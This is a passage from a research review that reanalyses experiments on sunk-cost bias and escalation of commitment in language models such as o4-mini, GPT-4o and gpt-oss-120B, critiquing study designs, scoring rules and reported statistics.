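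The model may also have recognised the task. The scenario comes from one of the best-known experiments on escalation and keeps Staw's division names, dollar amounts and dates of 1967 and 1972. A model copying the published human results would have given the most money to its own failures, so the data rule out simple imitation. But the model may still have known the lesson people draw from the experiment and applied it. Recognition can't fully explain every model's behaviour, since *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in another OpenAI model on either textbook or invented scenarios.

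Study 1 does not directly test for a sunk-cost effect because, like Staw's design, it has no condition in which neither division received an earlier investment. A partial check is possible if Barkett and colleagues kept Staw's two mirror-image sets of figures, in which one division recovers while the other declines. When the chosen division failed, choosers gave 20 − 4.65 = 15.35 million to the other division, which had recovered without the first investment. When the chosen division recovered, they gave it 14.41 million. A recovering division therefore got 0.94 million less if the model had funded it before. For inheritors, the same calculation gives 14.82 − 14.19 = 0.63 million less.

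A sunk-cost effect would have made these differences positive, favouring the funded division. They could mean that the model overcorrects and avoids whatever the company has already funded. A more ordinary explanation is that the first investment changes what a division's later results imply about its health. A division that recovered without an extra $10 million looks healthier than one that recovered with it, and a division that declined despite the money looks worse than one that declined without it. The calculation also assumes that the model treats the two division names alike. The calculation provides no evidence that past spending led the model to allocate more money, but it can't establish that the model ignores past spending in general.

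Finally, the investor makes only one decision after the results arrive, so the task can't show whether a model would enter the cycle described in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981). In that cycle, someone commits more resources after a setback, hoping to recover the loss, and so has more to recover if the next attempt fails. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that escalation may need longer involvement. The same model did escalate in their later studies, when it deliberated with a second model or had a personal stake in the failing division, so its behaviour as a lone investor doesn't show that it is generally immune to escalation.

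### The adviser's instructions

Study 2 keeps the company and the case materials but makes the model an outside financial consultant. The model reads that in 1967 the company's financial vice-president independently invested $10 million in one of the two divisions, again picked at random, and that the model had no part in the decision. It then sees five years of results, which show the funded division either recovering (success) or still declining (failure).

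The vice-president now consults the model for the first time and describes a plan for the next $20 million. In half of the trials he intends to reinvest in the same division, which he presents as a strategic continuation, and in the other half he intends to move the money to the other division. Barkett and colleagues call the plan to reinvest "escalation" and the plan to shift "rational", whatever the results were.

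These labels make sense only after an investment has failed. Reinvesting in a division that has recovered isn't escalation of commitment, because nothing has gone wrong. Moving money from that division to a declining one isn't obviously rational either. The labels could therefore mislead readers about half of the trials.

The failure trials also include a warning that senior management is monitoring the decision closely because of concerns about earlier research performance. The success trials have no such warning, so any difference between the adviser's answers after success and after failure may come from the results, the warning or both.

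### What "support" could mean

Barkett and colleagues report how often the model gave "support" in each of the four conditions, but they use the word in two ways. Their introduction describes the study as a test of whether the model will endorse or reject a poor follow-up decision, which suggests that support means agreeing with the vice-president's plan. But they also report that the model "supported escalation" in 520 of the 2,000 trials (26%) across all four conditions. That total includes trials where the vice-president wanted to shift the money, so here support seems to mean backing the division that received the first investment.

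Here are the four rates with what each would imply under the two readings:

| Results and plan | Support | If support means endorsing the plan | If support means backing the original division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, reinvest | 5.6% | Adviser nearly always opposes funding a recovering division | The same |
| Success, shift | 85.8% | Adviser usually approves moving money to a declining division | Adviser usually defends a recovering division |
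| Failure, reinvest | 0% | Adviser always opposes funding a failing division | The same |
| Failure, shift | 12.6% | Adviser usually opposes leaving a failing division | Adviser backs a failing division in about one trial in eight |

If support means endorsing the plan, only the 0% result is sensible. In 437 of 500 trials, the adviser would have opposed a plan to leave a failing division, and in 429 of 500 it would have approved a plan to leave a recovering one. This is close to the opposite of what a careful consultant would recommend, and it conflicts with Barkett and colleagues' conclusion that the model was rational in this study.

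The better reading is that the rates measure how often the adviser backed the original division, because three of the four then become reasonable or nearly so. On this reading, the adviser defended a recovering division when the vice-president wanted to leave it, and rarely defended a failing one. The 5.6% still makes no sense, because it would mean that the adviser backed a recovering division in only 28 of 500 trials when the vice-president wanted to stay with it. A tendency to contradict the vice-president would explain the difference between the two rates for a recovering division, but the adviser should then also have defended the failing division when the vice-president wanted to leave it, and it mostly did not.

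The 5.6% is also hard to reconcile with Study 1, where the same model, acting as an investor, gave a recovering division about $14 million of the $20 million on average. The averages and standard deviations imply that the division received more than half of the money in at least four in five investor trials after success. It would be surprising if the model opposed investing in the division in 94% of trials merely because a vice-president had asked for its opinion.

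The adviser may have objected to the size of the commitment. The investor usually left 5 or 6 million for the weaker division. If the vice-president proposed to put everything into the recovering division, an adviser that favored a similar split might have recommended moving a few million to the other. Someone sorting the replies strictly into yes and no could have counted that as opposition. This would account for the 5.6%, but Barkett and colleagues do not explain how they classified the written advice as yes or no. The individual replies should show whether this happened, and the paper links to the experiments and results.

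A misprint is unlikely, because the four rates agree with the published analysis of variance, which divides the variation among trials into parts due to the results, the plan and their combination. For example, the average support rate was 45.7% after success and 6.3% after failure, a difference of 0.394. With 500 trials in each condition, the part due to the results should be 500 × 0.394² ≈ 77.6, and the paper reports 77.62. The other parts also match. Any error must have happened earlier, when Barkett and colleagues wrote the prompts, labelled the conditions or sorted the replies.

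When the vice-president wanted to reinvest in his original, failing division, the adviser supported doing so in 0% of 500 trials. This is the most secure result because endorsing his plan and backing that division are the same recommendation in this case, so both readings of the result agree. If the trials are independent, a true rate above about 0.6% would be unlikely to produce no cases.

This result would also hold despite some coding errors. If the labels for success and failure were swapped, the adviser would have endorsed reinvestment after failure in 5.6% of trials, which is still rare. The conclusion would change only if yes and no were reversed, because the adviser would then have approved every plan to reinvest in a failing division. Nothing in Study 1 suggests that the model would do this.

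The 0% is less informative about why the adviser refused, because the adviser also opposed reinvestment in nearly all trials after success. The bad results lowered its support by only 5.6 percentage points. An adviser that generally objected to putting more money into the same division would produce almost the same numbers. Arkes and Blumer's airline scenarios have a similar problem, since a general reluctance to spend could look like resistance to sunk costs. To show that the adviser refused because the division was failing, Barkett and colleagues would need it to approve reinvestment when the division was doing well.

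### Comparing the investor with the adviser

Study 1 measures dollars and Study 2 measures support, so the nearest common measure is whether the model favoured giving the failing division most of the new money. The adviser supported the vice-president's plan to reinvest in none of its 500 cases. In the 500 cases where the investor had chosen the failing division itself, it never gave that division more than $8 million of the $20 million.

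The largest amount the investor gave to a failing division it had inherited was $12 million, so it gave that division most of the money at least once. The average and standard deviation imply that this happened in fewer than 5% of trials. The rate of escalation was therefore at or near zero in all three positions, and the comparison can't show whether advising makes a model more or less inclined to escalate. The bad news may have been too clear for a modest bias in any role to change the answer. A test with a division only slightly worse than its rival would be more likely to show a difference.

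Even a clear difference between the studies would be hard to attribute to role, because the investor divides the money with no proposal to consider, while the adviser responds to a senior person who has already formed a view. When he wants to reinvest, he has also described his plan favourably. This should make agreement more likely, which makes the adviser's refusal to back the failing division more impressive. A model acting mainly to please its principal would have approved at least some of these plans.

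The extra pressure may work in the other direction. After failure, the adviser reads that management is worried about past research performance, which is close to a hint that the old investment was a mistake. The investor who chose the division is under scrutiny after both success and failure, while the investor who inherited it is under none. Neither investor matches the adviser on both pressure and responsibility for the first choice. The chooser is the better match for pressure after failure, and the inheritor is the better match for not having made the first choice.

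In Study 2, the model always advises the vice-president who made the first investment, so the study can't separate the effect of giving advice from the effect of advising someone who has a decision to defend. A vice-president who had inherited the failing division might propose the same plan for different reasons, and a model might respond to him differently. Study 2 also has no version in which the vice-president had invested nothing, so it can't test whether a model giving advice is influenced by another person's past spending. The human evidence suggests that people give such spending some weight.

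A cleaner experiment would ask both the investor and the adviser to name a dollar split, using the same figures and the same level of scrutiny. In some trials nobody would propose a plan. In others, both would read the same proposal, from either the adviser's principal or one of the investor's colleagues. Each version would need trials with and without the first $10 million, and divisions whose results ranged from slightly disappointing to hopeless. If the adviser gave a failing division more than the investor did only when the principal wanted to reinvest, deference to the principal would probably be the cause. If it gave more even when nobody had proposed a plan, the advisory role itself would be the likelier cause.

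## Two models deciding together, and a model given a personal stake

When o4-mini invested alone, it moved most of the money out of failing divisions. In their last two studies, Barkett and colleagues changed the model's situation again and got very different results. In Study 3, two copies of the model deliberated over how to divide the money. In Study 4, a single model played an executive whose wealth, reputation and family finances depended on a failing division.

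### Peers, or a decision-maker with an assistant

In all 500 trials of Study 3, the decision-maker had made the first investment, and it had failed. The two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before the final decision. In 251 trials, the prompt described them as peers who would decide jointly. In the other 249, one copy played a vice-president who alone made the decision, and the other played an assistant who could only advise.

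The peers escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%), and the vice-president did so in 115 of 249 (46.2%). Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 53 percentage points in samples of this size. Barkett and colleagues conclude that deliberation among models may amplify bias instead of correcting it. Their discussion section lists Study 3 among the studies in which the model decided rationally, which seems inconsistent with the peers' 99.2% escalation rate.

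The paper does not state what counted as escalation. The obvious rule would be that the failing division received more than half of the $20 million, but the paper's other figures don't settle the matter. It reports a "consumer ratio", apparently the share of the money that went to Consumer Products, which averaged 0.462 under the vice-president, 0.992 among peers and 0.487 overall. The first two numbers are the same as the escalation rates, and weighted by the number of trials they average 0.728, the overall escalation rate, rather than 0.487. They can't be correct as shares of the money, because peers who gave Consumer 99.2% would have brought the overall average to 0.498 even if every vice-president had given it nothing.

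The overall figure of 0.487 is probably right, because it agrees with a separate statistic. The amounts given to the two divisions differed by $12.70 million on average, with a standard deviation of 7.54 million. If r is Consumer's share, this difference is 40 × |r − 0.5| million, so the average of (r − 0.5)² should be

(12.70² + 7.54²) / 40² ≈ 0.136.

The overall ratio has a standard deviation of 0.369 and lies 0.013 below one half, which gives 0.369² + 0.013² ≈ 0.136 as well. The two group ratios therefore probably result from a copying error, and the paper has no usable average for the money either group gave to the failing division.

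The same figures rule out a reading of Study 3 in which the same division failed in every trial and escalation meant giving it more than half. If that division was Consumer, it received half or less in only 27.2% of trials, and those trials would have had to give it a negative amount to produce both the average of 0.487 and the average difference of 12.70 million. The arithmetic also fails if the division was Industrial. Either the failing division varied between trials, which would be good practice, or escalation was not scored by whether the failing division received more than half.

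The rule for counting escalation matters because the lone investor in Study 1 gave an average of 4.65 million to a failing division it had chosen, though never more than 8 million. None of its trials counted as escalation under a majority rule, but most probably would have if any amount above 4 million had counted.

### The missing lone model

Study 3 has no condition in which a single model answers the same prompts alone and is scored the same way. If the majority rule applied, the vice-president's 46.2% needs explaining as much as the peers' 99.2%. The vice-president decides alone, like the investor in Study 1, and the only change to the role is the addition of an assistant. The conversation, a change in the prompt's wording, or a change in the scoring could have caused the rise from zero to 46.2%.

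Experiments on debate between models show how much such a control can change the conclusion. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answer multiple-choice exam questions separately. When the copies disagreed, each answered again in three separate runs. In the first it only reconsidered its answer, in the second it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it also saw their reasoning.

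The copies changed their answers 47% of the time after seeing the others' answers and 37% of the time when they reconsidered alone, so much of the change would have happened without peers. Peers did have some influence, because 29% of the answers that the copies kept when they reconsidered were switched to a peer's answer once the peers' answers were visible. Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers when they reconsider alone. On the same exam, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

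Three rounds of messages give o4-mini several chances to reconsider, and nobody knows how it would decide if it had the same chances while working alone. A suitable control would give a single model three rounds, with a request to think again in place of each message.

### Agreement between peers

A plausible explanation for the 99.2% is that the two copies avoided disagreeing with each other. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that models often abandon correct answers after reading a peer's reasoning, and tend to go along with flawed arguments instead of challenging them. This happened even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna found in *The Cost of Consensus* that debate among copies of one model amplifies errors, and on hard tests often does worse than a single copy working alone.

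However, agreement can explain the result in Study 3 only if at least one copy usually began by arguing for the failing division, which could be checked in the opening messages. If each copy would withdraw from that division when alone, as o4-mini did in Study 1, two agreeable copies should withdraw together. In Hao and colleagues' work, GPT-4o followed its peers towards good answers as well as bad ones. When they controlled which answers it saw from its four peers, its accuracy was 6% if none of the peers was right and 89% if three were.

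Conversation might also create a preference that neither model had alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction can magnify individual models' biases, produce new ones or overturn their individual preferences. It also found that these effects depend on the number of models in unexpected ways. So a reversal like the one in Study 3 is possible.

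Discussion between models doesn't usually have this effect, though. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested for group polarisation, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction it already favoured. The average shift across 24 configurations was −0.09 points on the rating scale, which is close to zero. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) did find that playing together exaggerated differences in risk-taking, but its groups mixed different models, whereas Study 3 pairs a model with itself.

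There appears to be no direct replication of Study 3. The closest follow-up is *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis by the study's first author. In it, two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, each rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each copy then saw the other's rating and could revise its own. The thesis counted any move of more than 0.01 towards the other copy's rating as deference.

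With equal status, the two copies deferred in 42.5% and 44.1% of trials. When the prompt made one a senior expert and the other a junior trainee, the senior deferred in 24.1% and the junior in 59.2%. The average was about 43% for the equal pair and 42% for the unequal pair, so rank changed which copy deferred but had little effect on the overall rate. This is evidence that peers are not more agreeable overall than a superior and a subordinate.

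The thesis suggests one reason why the vice-president escalated less than the peers. A model yields less to its partner when the prompt puts it in charge, so a vice-president who would have withdrawn if deciding alone is more likely to stick to that decision. This doesn't explain why the partner would argue for the failing division.

How the prompt conveys rank also matters. In a pilot for the thesis, describing each copy's credentials produced a gap in deference of only 6 percentage points, which could be chance. The gap reached 35 points when the prompt specified whose judgement took precedence. Barkett suggests that the models were following an instruction about how to weigh the two opinions rather than responding to prestige. Study 3's prompts also include such an instruction, either that the copies decide jointly or that one of them decides. However, the thesis's film-review task involves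 no past investment, and the thesis has no condition in which a copy revises its rating alone.

### Pairs that share a risk

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* tests more directly whether like-minded partners push each other to extremes when they face repeated risks. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, a game that 764 people had already played. Each player chooses one of nine locations. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4, and so on up to 81 for location 9, but a predator is more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations. A player who is attacked loses 10 points, and players have to learn the odds from experience.

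Each agent played 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, both agents chose a location, and the pair ended up at the midpoint and shared the reward or loss. A short description in the prompt made each agent cautious, neutral or risk-seeking. In 100 of the study's 400 pairs, both agents were risk-seeking.

The risk-seeking pairs chose slightly less boldly together than alone, with their average choice falling from 7.18 to 6.93. They should have become bolder if agreement between like-minded models made their choices more extreme. Across all pairs, partners moved towards each other, as people do, but the more cautious agent moved further, by about 0.67 of a location compared with 0.36 for the bolder one. Among people, the bolder partner moved further, by 0.54 compared with 0.34. The models' tilt towards risk may be due more to points than to social pressure, because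 bolder agents had earned much more when they played alone.

In each round, people also adjusted to their partner's last move. Okada and colleagues detected no such response in the agents, which adjusted only weakly to the distance between themselves and their partners. The agents therefore reached compromises with little mutual adjustment.

This weakens the case that pairing models generally leads to extreme decisions, but it doesn't refute the result in Study 3. The partners in the game saw only each other's choices, exchanged no arguments, and had not already made a failed investment. Models that exchange messages could still persuade each other to escalate.

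### Could the pairs have been defending themselves?

Self-justification predicts the wrong result in Study 3. The vice-president is solely responsible for the next decision, while the peers can share responsibility. If models escalated to defend their competence, the vice-president should have had at least as much reason to escalate as the peers, yet the peers escalated about twice as often. Two models that share a past failure may reinforce each other's excuses, but that explanation makes conversation the cause and doesn't explain why the lone investor in Study 1 made no excuses.

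The game adds some evidence on how agents treat shared failures. After each round, the players divided credit for a reward or blame for an attack between themselves and their partner, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, people claimed 0.081 more credit than blame, and the agents claimed 0.031 more. The agents chose an even split 74% of the time. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences showed less of this self-serving bias. In agents, the link disappeared once Okada and colleagues accounted for the distance between the partners.

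The agents show a small bias, but there is no sign that it affects their choices. Okada and colleagues warn that an agent's answers about responsibility may poorly predict its decisions. Xiao and Yu likewise detected no effect on search agents when they described failed work as the model's own.

The agents reacted less to an attack than people did, but this is weak evidence of commitment to a failing choice. When both partners had been in the same place, people's next location was about 0.36 lower after an attack than after a reward. For agents the difference was only 0.04. The agents had been told that a player can learn very little from a single outcome, and they had already had 120 rounds to learn the odds, so staying put after one loss was reasonable.

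### An executive with money in the failing division

Study 4 removes the partner and the two-stage decision. In 2,000 trials, the model plays a vice-president of finance who has championed one research division for more than two decades. That division has been declining while a rival division gains momentum. The executive's stock options, reputation, and possibly job depend on the declining division. The executive is also going through a divorce and must pay for a child's college education.

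The model then divides $50 million between the two divisions. According to the prompt, the decision will shape the executive's future and legacy, and the model should weigh it as a leader who faces sunk costs and has a reputation to manage. On average the model gave the declining division 68.95% of the money, or about $34.5 million. In 97.45% of trials it gave that division at least 60%.

Nearly all of the answers were probably either 64.61% or 83.60%. The 25th percentile and the median are both 64.61%, so at least a quarter of the answers were exactly that number. The 75th percentile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so about another quarter must have been exactly 83.60%. The paper also reports 1,432 answers between 60% and 74%, and 517 above 75%. If every answer in the first group was 64.61% and every answer in the second was 83.60%, the average would be about 69.0% and the standard deviation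 about 9.2 points, close to the reported 68.95% and 9.46 points.

The 2,000 trials therefore contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials would. The values are also odd, because 64.61% of $50 million is $32.305 million. A model might well choose $30 million or $35 million repeatedly, but it is strange for it to independently name such an exact sum more than a thousand times. The individual responses should show whether the program reused stored answers or misread the amounts.

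Barkett and colleagues test the average against 50%, which they treat as the neutral answer. There is no reason to consider an even split neutral when one division is declining and the other is growing. The best available comparison is with Study 1, where the same model gave 23% of the money to a failing division it had chosen. The rise from 23% to 69% is large enough that the new prompt very probably changed the model's behaviour. But that prompt differed from Study 1's in many ways, including the sum, the company's situation and all the personal pressures. Barkett and colleagues also state that the identity framing accounts for about 44% of the variance in escalation. Every trial had this framing, so it can't explain any difference between trials.

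### Self-interest or escalation

The allocation in Study 4 may be bad for the company without being escalation of commitment. An executive whose options depend on one division would gain by funding it even if the past spending and the two decades of support had never happened.

A small extension of the earlier calculation shows how strong this incentive would need to be. Suppose again that earnings grow with the square root of the money invested, with a and b measuring how productive research is in the declining division and in the other one. Suppose also that the executive values each dollar earned by the declining division m times as much as a dollar earned by the other. If x million dollars go to the declining division, the executive's best allocation satisfies

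(50 − x) / x = (b / (a × m))².

Study 1's allocation to failing divisions would be optimal if b/a were 1.82. At that ratio, an investor concerned with the company as a whole (m = 1) would give the declining division 23% of the money. Giving it 69% is best when m is about 2.7, and stock options concentrated in one division could easily create a preference that strong. The model's answer would then be sensible for the character, and its fault would be a conflict of interest rather than an attachment to past investment.

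The model also made no earlier decision. The prompt assigns it the role of an executive who spent 20 years supporting the division. Study 4 therefore tests how o4-mini portrays a compromised executive, and most readers would expect such a character to protect the division.

Separating the motives would require varying them one at a time. The stock options could depend on the growing division while the executive's history stayed the same. Self-interest would then favour the growing division, while the wish to justify 20 years of support would favour the declining one. Another version could give the same history and options to a colleague and instruct the model to act only for the company.

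### Obeying a persona

Other experiments confirm that a short character description can control how a model handles risk. While choosing descriptions for their game, Okada and colleagues tried one that said risk-taking is generally unwise and that the agent leans towards the safer option. The description did not mention the game, but all 50 agents given it stayed at location 1 for all 120 rounds, earning one point a round, and never tested whether location 2 was safe.

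In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a simulated slot machine as characters with different amounts of money. The model could play up to 50 rounds and stop at any point. The Rich character had $10,000 and the goal of preserving wealth and avoiding unnecessary risk. The Middle character had $500 and sought steady growth. The Poor character had $50 and instructions to take calculated risks to improve its finances.

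The Poor character played 37.4 rounds on average, compared with 7.8 for Middle and 1.1 for Rich. At least half of the Poor sessions reached the 50-round limit, whereas the Rich character placed 16 bets in 150 sessions. The order was the same on all three machines, including one that paid double 35% of the time and so returned an average of 70 cents per dollar bet.

Dubedy links this pattern to loss framing, reasoning that poverty puts the character in the position of someone trying to escape a loss. But the Poor character hasn't lost anything when it starts with $50, and its explicit instruction to take risks is a simpler explanation. Dubedy acknowledges that the model may only be completing a stereotype of poor and rich people, and that the starting balances differ by a factor of 200. Giving all three characters the same goal but different balances would show how much the money itself matters.

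The Poor character's persistence resembles escalation in one respect, because experience hardly affected its view of the machine. It rated the risk from 0 to 100 in every round, and the correlation between the rating and the number of rounds played was only 0.03. In a session full of losses, a model like this will keep playing as long as its character description favours it.

But the model didn't raise its bets to recover its losses. The Poor character's bets stayed small and steady whether it had been winning or losing. The Middle character bet about $25 after losses and about $30 after two or more wins in a row, whereas a gambler chasing losses would bet more after losing. The persona seems to have determined how long the model played without making past losses weigh more in its decisions. Bose similarly found that personality prompts did not produce a sunk-cost effect in another OpenAI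 model.

Obedience to a persona is therefore the best-supported explanation of Study 4, and it doesn't require self-justification. It fits Study 3 less well, because telling two models to decide jointly gives them a reason to agree but no obvious reason to choose the failing division.

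## Question batteries that vary past spending or who made the decision

The executive prompt in Barkett and colleagues' last study changed many details at once, so it is unclear which one affected o4-mini's answer. A simpler approach is to write a short question, change one detail, and compare a model's answers to the two versions. Researchers usually test many biases at once this way, using a set of questions called a battery. Some batteries change who made an earlier decision, and others change whether money has already been spent on a project.

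### Changing one's own decision or someone else's

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) presents a battery of tests for 30 biases. Its escalation test is based on Staw's work on responsibility. The model reads about a past decision, attributed either to the model itself or to an independent actor, and then sees evidence that the decision should have been different. It then rates its intention to change the decision, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A model that escalates to defend itself should be less willing to change a decision described as its own.

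GPT-4o wrote most of the material. It produced 200 management scenarios, one for each of eight managers in each of 25 industry groups. In one, a clinical operations manager decides whether to begin the last phase of a drug trial. For each bias, GPT-4o then filled in a fixed template five times per scenario, which gave 1,000 pairs of questions. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 of the 30,000 pairs by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic of the test.

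The usual form of their score for a pair of answers is

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the ratings in the two versions and k is either 1 or −1, which sets the sign. The score runs from −1 to 1. In the escalation test, a positive score means that the model was less willing to change its own decision than someone else's.

GPT-4o's average was 0.12. A model would score about that if it always rated its own decision 70% and another actor's 80%, since 10/80 = 0.125. It would also average 0.12 if it rated its own decision 0% and the other actor's higher in 12% of pairs, each of which scores 1, and rated the two equally in the rest. The same 10-point gap also raises the score more at the bottom of the scale, where ratings of 10% and 20% score 0.5. The result therefore shows a small average tendency toward escalation, but not how many percentage points separated GPT-4o's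 two ratings.

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from eight developers, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large and several sizes of Llama. Escalation ranks 21st among the biases by average score across models. The tenth-ranked bias, a preference for immediate rewards, averages 0.24, so escalation averages at most 0.24. All 20 models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

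Even a clear difference in this test could have causes other than self-justification. Someone who made a decision presumably knows the reasons for it, which is a sensible reason to be slower to drop it. A manager may also have less authority to overturn someone else's decision, which would make a model less willing to change that decision and could hide a real attachment to its own. In addition, the question is about change after evidence that change was needed, so a model may give both decisions ratings near 100%, leaving little room for a difference.

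Other tests in the battery suggest that these models had little attachment to what they already held. In one, the models chose whether to sell an asset that had gained value or one that had lost value. People tend to sell the winner and keep the loser, but the models on average strongly preferred to sell the loser. They also tended to reject whichever option the question described as the status quo. This matches o4-mini's behaviour as a lone investor, when it moved most of the money out of failing divisions.

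Two more of GPT-4o's results bear on whether it defends its own decisions. In one test, the model saw a list of arguments against a proposal it had put forward, and was told either that it had decided on the proposal or that it had not yet decided. It scored 0.00, so having decided did not lead it, on average, to dismiss more of the arguments. In another test, the model rated how far its own qualities explained its performance on a task it had either completed or failed. It scored 0.59, because it credited itself for success much more than it blamed itself for failure. GPT-4o therefore explained its performance in a self-flattering way but showed only a weak tendency to stand by its decisions.

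None of the 30 tests measures the sunk-cost effect. The closest one measures mental accounting, the habit of treating equal sums differently depending on what they were for. In one version, an investment is lost and the model decides whether to make it again. In the other, an unrelated loss of the same size occurs and the model decides whether to go ahead with a planned investment. GPT-4o scored 0.74, so the kind of loss made a large difference to its answers. However, losing an investment may also be evidence that the next one is risky, and neither version involves continuing an unfinished project.

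In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later reused Malberg and colleagues' questions and listed sunk cost among the biases they cover. They also credit Malberg and colleagues with finding that models recommend continuing failing projects when the prompt mentions sunk costs. The original paper contains no such test, so it isn't evidence of a sunk-cost effect.

### A sunk-cost answer at the blackjack table

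In *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making*, Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz (2024) gave GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 questions on nine biases, including the sunk-cost fallacy. In the sunk-cost question, a blackjack player with 500 dollars in chips has lost 150 dollars in 20 minutes and must either stay at the table or move to another.

In one answer, Llama 3.1 chose to stay at the table and gave as its reason, "I have already invested $500 in chips". It added that moving would mean giving up its potential winnings. This sunk-cost reasoning contains two mistakes. The $150 already lost is gone whichever table the player chooses, so it is no reason to stay. The other $350 is not a sunk cost, because the player still has those chips and can take them to the next table.

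The other published answers show how hard this question is to score. In one, Gemma 2 chose to stay on the grounds that changing tables would not fundamentally change the odds. In another, it chose to move, partly for a possible change in momentum. If the two tables offer the same odds, neither choice is better, even though the reason for staying is sound and the appeal to momentum is superstition. In one answer, Llama 3.1 rejected both options and stopped playing, on the grounds that its bad luck would continue.

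Saeedi and colleagues classed answers as "elaborate" if they rested on statistical reasoning and "intuitive" if they rested on a mental shortcut. They report that GPT-4o reached 82% on the sunk-cost question. In their scoring example, the option a model picks determines the class. If they scored the casino question the same way, with moving as the correct answer, a model would count as biased if it stayed for a good reason and as rational if it moved out of superstition.

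They also don't describe a version in which the player has lost nothing, so we can't tell from the 82% whether the loss changed GPT-4o's choice. A model might prefer to stay or to move regardless of what happened in the previous 20 minutes. The Llama answer is good evidence that a model can produce sunk-cost reasoning, but it doesn't show how often past spending affects what models choose.

### Past spending as the only difference

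Bose's PsyAgentBench is a set of classic psychology experiments rewritten for language models. In the sunk-cost experiment, the model reads a description of a project and chooses whether to continue it. One version of the prompt includes a sentence about money already invested, and the other omits it. The sunk-cost effect is the share of answers in favor of continuing when the prompt includes the sentence, minus the share when it doesn't.

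Bose measured this difference in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, under twelve conditions with 160 answers each. The prompt either named the psychological experiment or presented the question as a routine task. The project came either from the textbook version of the experiment or from an invented scenario with the same structure, which was less likely to be in the model's training data. The prompt also assigned the model either no personality, an agreeable one that values group harmony, or a disagreeable one that is sceptical and comfortable with dissent.

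The effect was 0.000 in nine of the twelve conditions. The other three all used the disagreeable personality and had effects of 0.006, −0.013 and −0.019. These are differences of one, two and three answers out of 160, and the two negative effects are in the opposite direction to a sunk-cost effect. Bose's figure for people is about 0.35, meaning past spending raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points.

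This is the cleanest single-question test of past spending, because the two versions differ by one sentence. It supports the view that gpt-oss-120B does not weigh past spending heavily. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate bias, because the scenarios also state that the project has poor prospects and that abandoning it is more cost-effective, which nearly gives away the answer.

### Why a result of zero may hide a bias

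A floor effect occurs when answers are already so close to the bottom of a scale that a real influence can't produce a visible change. Suppose a sentence about past spending multiplies a model's odds of continuing by seven. A model that would otherwise continue 30% of the time would then continue 75% of the time, a larger effect than the one in people. But if the model would otherwise continue only once in 500 answers, the same bias would raise the rate to about 1.4%. In 160 answers, it would continue about twice instead of not at all.

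Bose reports only the differences in continuation rate between the versions, and in nine of the twelve conditions the difference was exactly zero. The model answered with some randomness, so repeated answers to an open question should vary. If it had continued 30% of the time in both versions, two sets of 160 answers would contain exactly the same number of decisions to continue only about once in 20 attempts. Nine exact ties would then be almost impossible, so the answers must have been nearly unanimous, at least for each separate question. Since the text recommends abandoning the project, the model most likely abandoned it almost every time.

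Bose left another experiment out of the main results because of a similar problem. It tested whether a model is more likely to grant a costly request from someone who has done it a favour. With or without the favour, the model complied in 100% of cases when given an agreeable personality and in about 0% when given a disagreeable one, which left no room for the favour to have an effect. In the sunk-cost questions, the statement about cost-effectiveness may have determined the answer in the same way.

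The comparison with people is also uneven. Bose notes that the human figures summarize varied studies. In Arkes and Blumer's aircraft scenarios, for example, participants had to judge whether finishing was worthwhile. People might show a much smaller effect if they were told that stopping was the better use of money. A fair comparison would give people and models the same text.

A more sensitive test would look for the point at which the model changes its mind. In the earlier worked example, where finishing costs 2 million dollars and could return 5 million, an unbiased decision-maker should switch from stopping to continuing when the chance of success passes 40%. Researchers could ask about many chances of success, with and without 8 million dollars of past spending, and see whether the switch comes earlier when the money has been spent. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the strength of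 the bias is then

λ = (p₀ − p₁) × R / C,

where p₀ and p₁ are the switching points without and with past spending, R is the possible return and C is the amount already spent. If past spending moved the switching point from 40% to 36%, λ would be 0.04 × 5/8 = 0.025. A model that overcorrects for past spending would instead switch later than 40%.

### When naming an experiment creates the effect

The other danger is that a test finds a bias the model would not normally show. Bose's clearest example is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In the original, a participant says which of three lines matches a reference line after several of the experimenter's confederates have given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. In the version for models, five scripted participants write a wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model responds.

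When the prompt presented the line comparison as a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group in 120 answers. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model followed the group 83.3% of the time. In those answers it identified the correct line before giving the group's answer, so it had not misread the lines.

Bose found a similar jump for framing, where people choose differently depending on whether a question describes the same outcomes as gains or as losses. These are the results for gpt-oss-120B with no personality in the prompt. The figures for conformity are percentages of answers, and the others are differences in percentage points:

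| | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 39.2 |
| Framing | 2.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | 78.7 |
| Sunk cost | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

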